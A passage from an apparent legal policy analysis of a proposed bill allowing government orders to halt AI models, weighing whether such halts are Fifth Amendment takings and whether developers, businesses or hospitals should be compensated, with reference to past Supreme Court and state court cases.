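The fund should probably exclude ordinary business losses. Shutting down a popular model could cost thousands of companies money at once, and they can buy insurance or arrange a second supplier more easily than a patient can. An exception for small utilities and rural hospitals might be fair, since they may have no realistic alternative.

### Would a halt order be a taking?

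The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer could argue that a halt order takes its model, and a data center owner could make a similar claim about its equipment. Courts have usually been unsympathetic to such claims when the government stops a business without using its property.

The closest precedent may be a wartime order that closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could move to more essential work. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, even though the mine owners lost income, because the government had not occupied the mines or used them itself. A halt order would similarly leave the developer in possession of its model. This comparison is an inference, and a developer could point out that the mining order was a temporary measure during a world war.

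When a regulation leaves owners in possession of their property, courts usually decide whether it is a taking by considering its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. A genuine danger would help the government's case, because nobody has a general right to use property in a way that seriously threatens others. A short order would also help. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, and in 2020 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected a takings claim over Governor Wolf's temporary business closures. A developer would have a better case if an order based on weak evidence made its only product worthless for years, which is another reason to put an end date in H.R. 9917.

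The result could change if officials seized the model's weights for government use or took over a data center to run their own systems. That would be more like taking over a hotel, which a state must pay for under the model state act, than closing a restaurant. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed landlords to pursue compensation for CDC's eviction ban, reasoning that the ban had forced them to let tenants stay on their property, but a halt order would not ordinarily force a company to let anyone occupy its property.

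Customers would have a weaker claim to compensation than the developer. During the First World War, the government took a steel mill's entire output, including steel that a company had contracted to buy at a favorable price. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the company's contract without taking it, so it owed the company nothing. A hospital that lost access to a halted model would probably lose for the same reason.

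Congress can compensate companies for a halt even when the Constitution does not require it. Paying for every halt would reward companies for building systems dangerous enough to stop, and might make officials hesitate when they should act. The case for paying is stronger when a court finds that the government lacked adequate evidence, or when officials shut down the wrong system. Payment could then cover documented costs, such as restarting computers and refunding customers, without guaranteeing the developer's expected profits.
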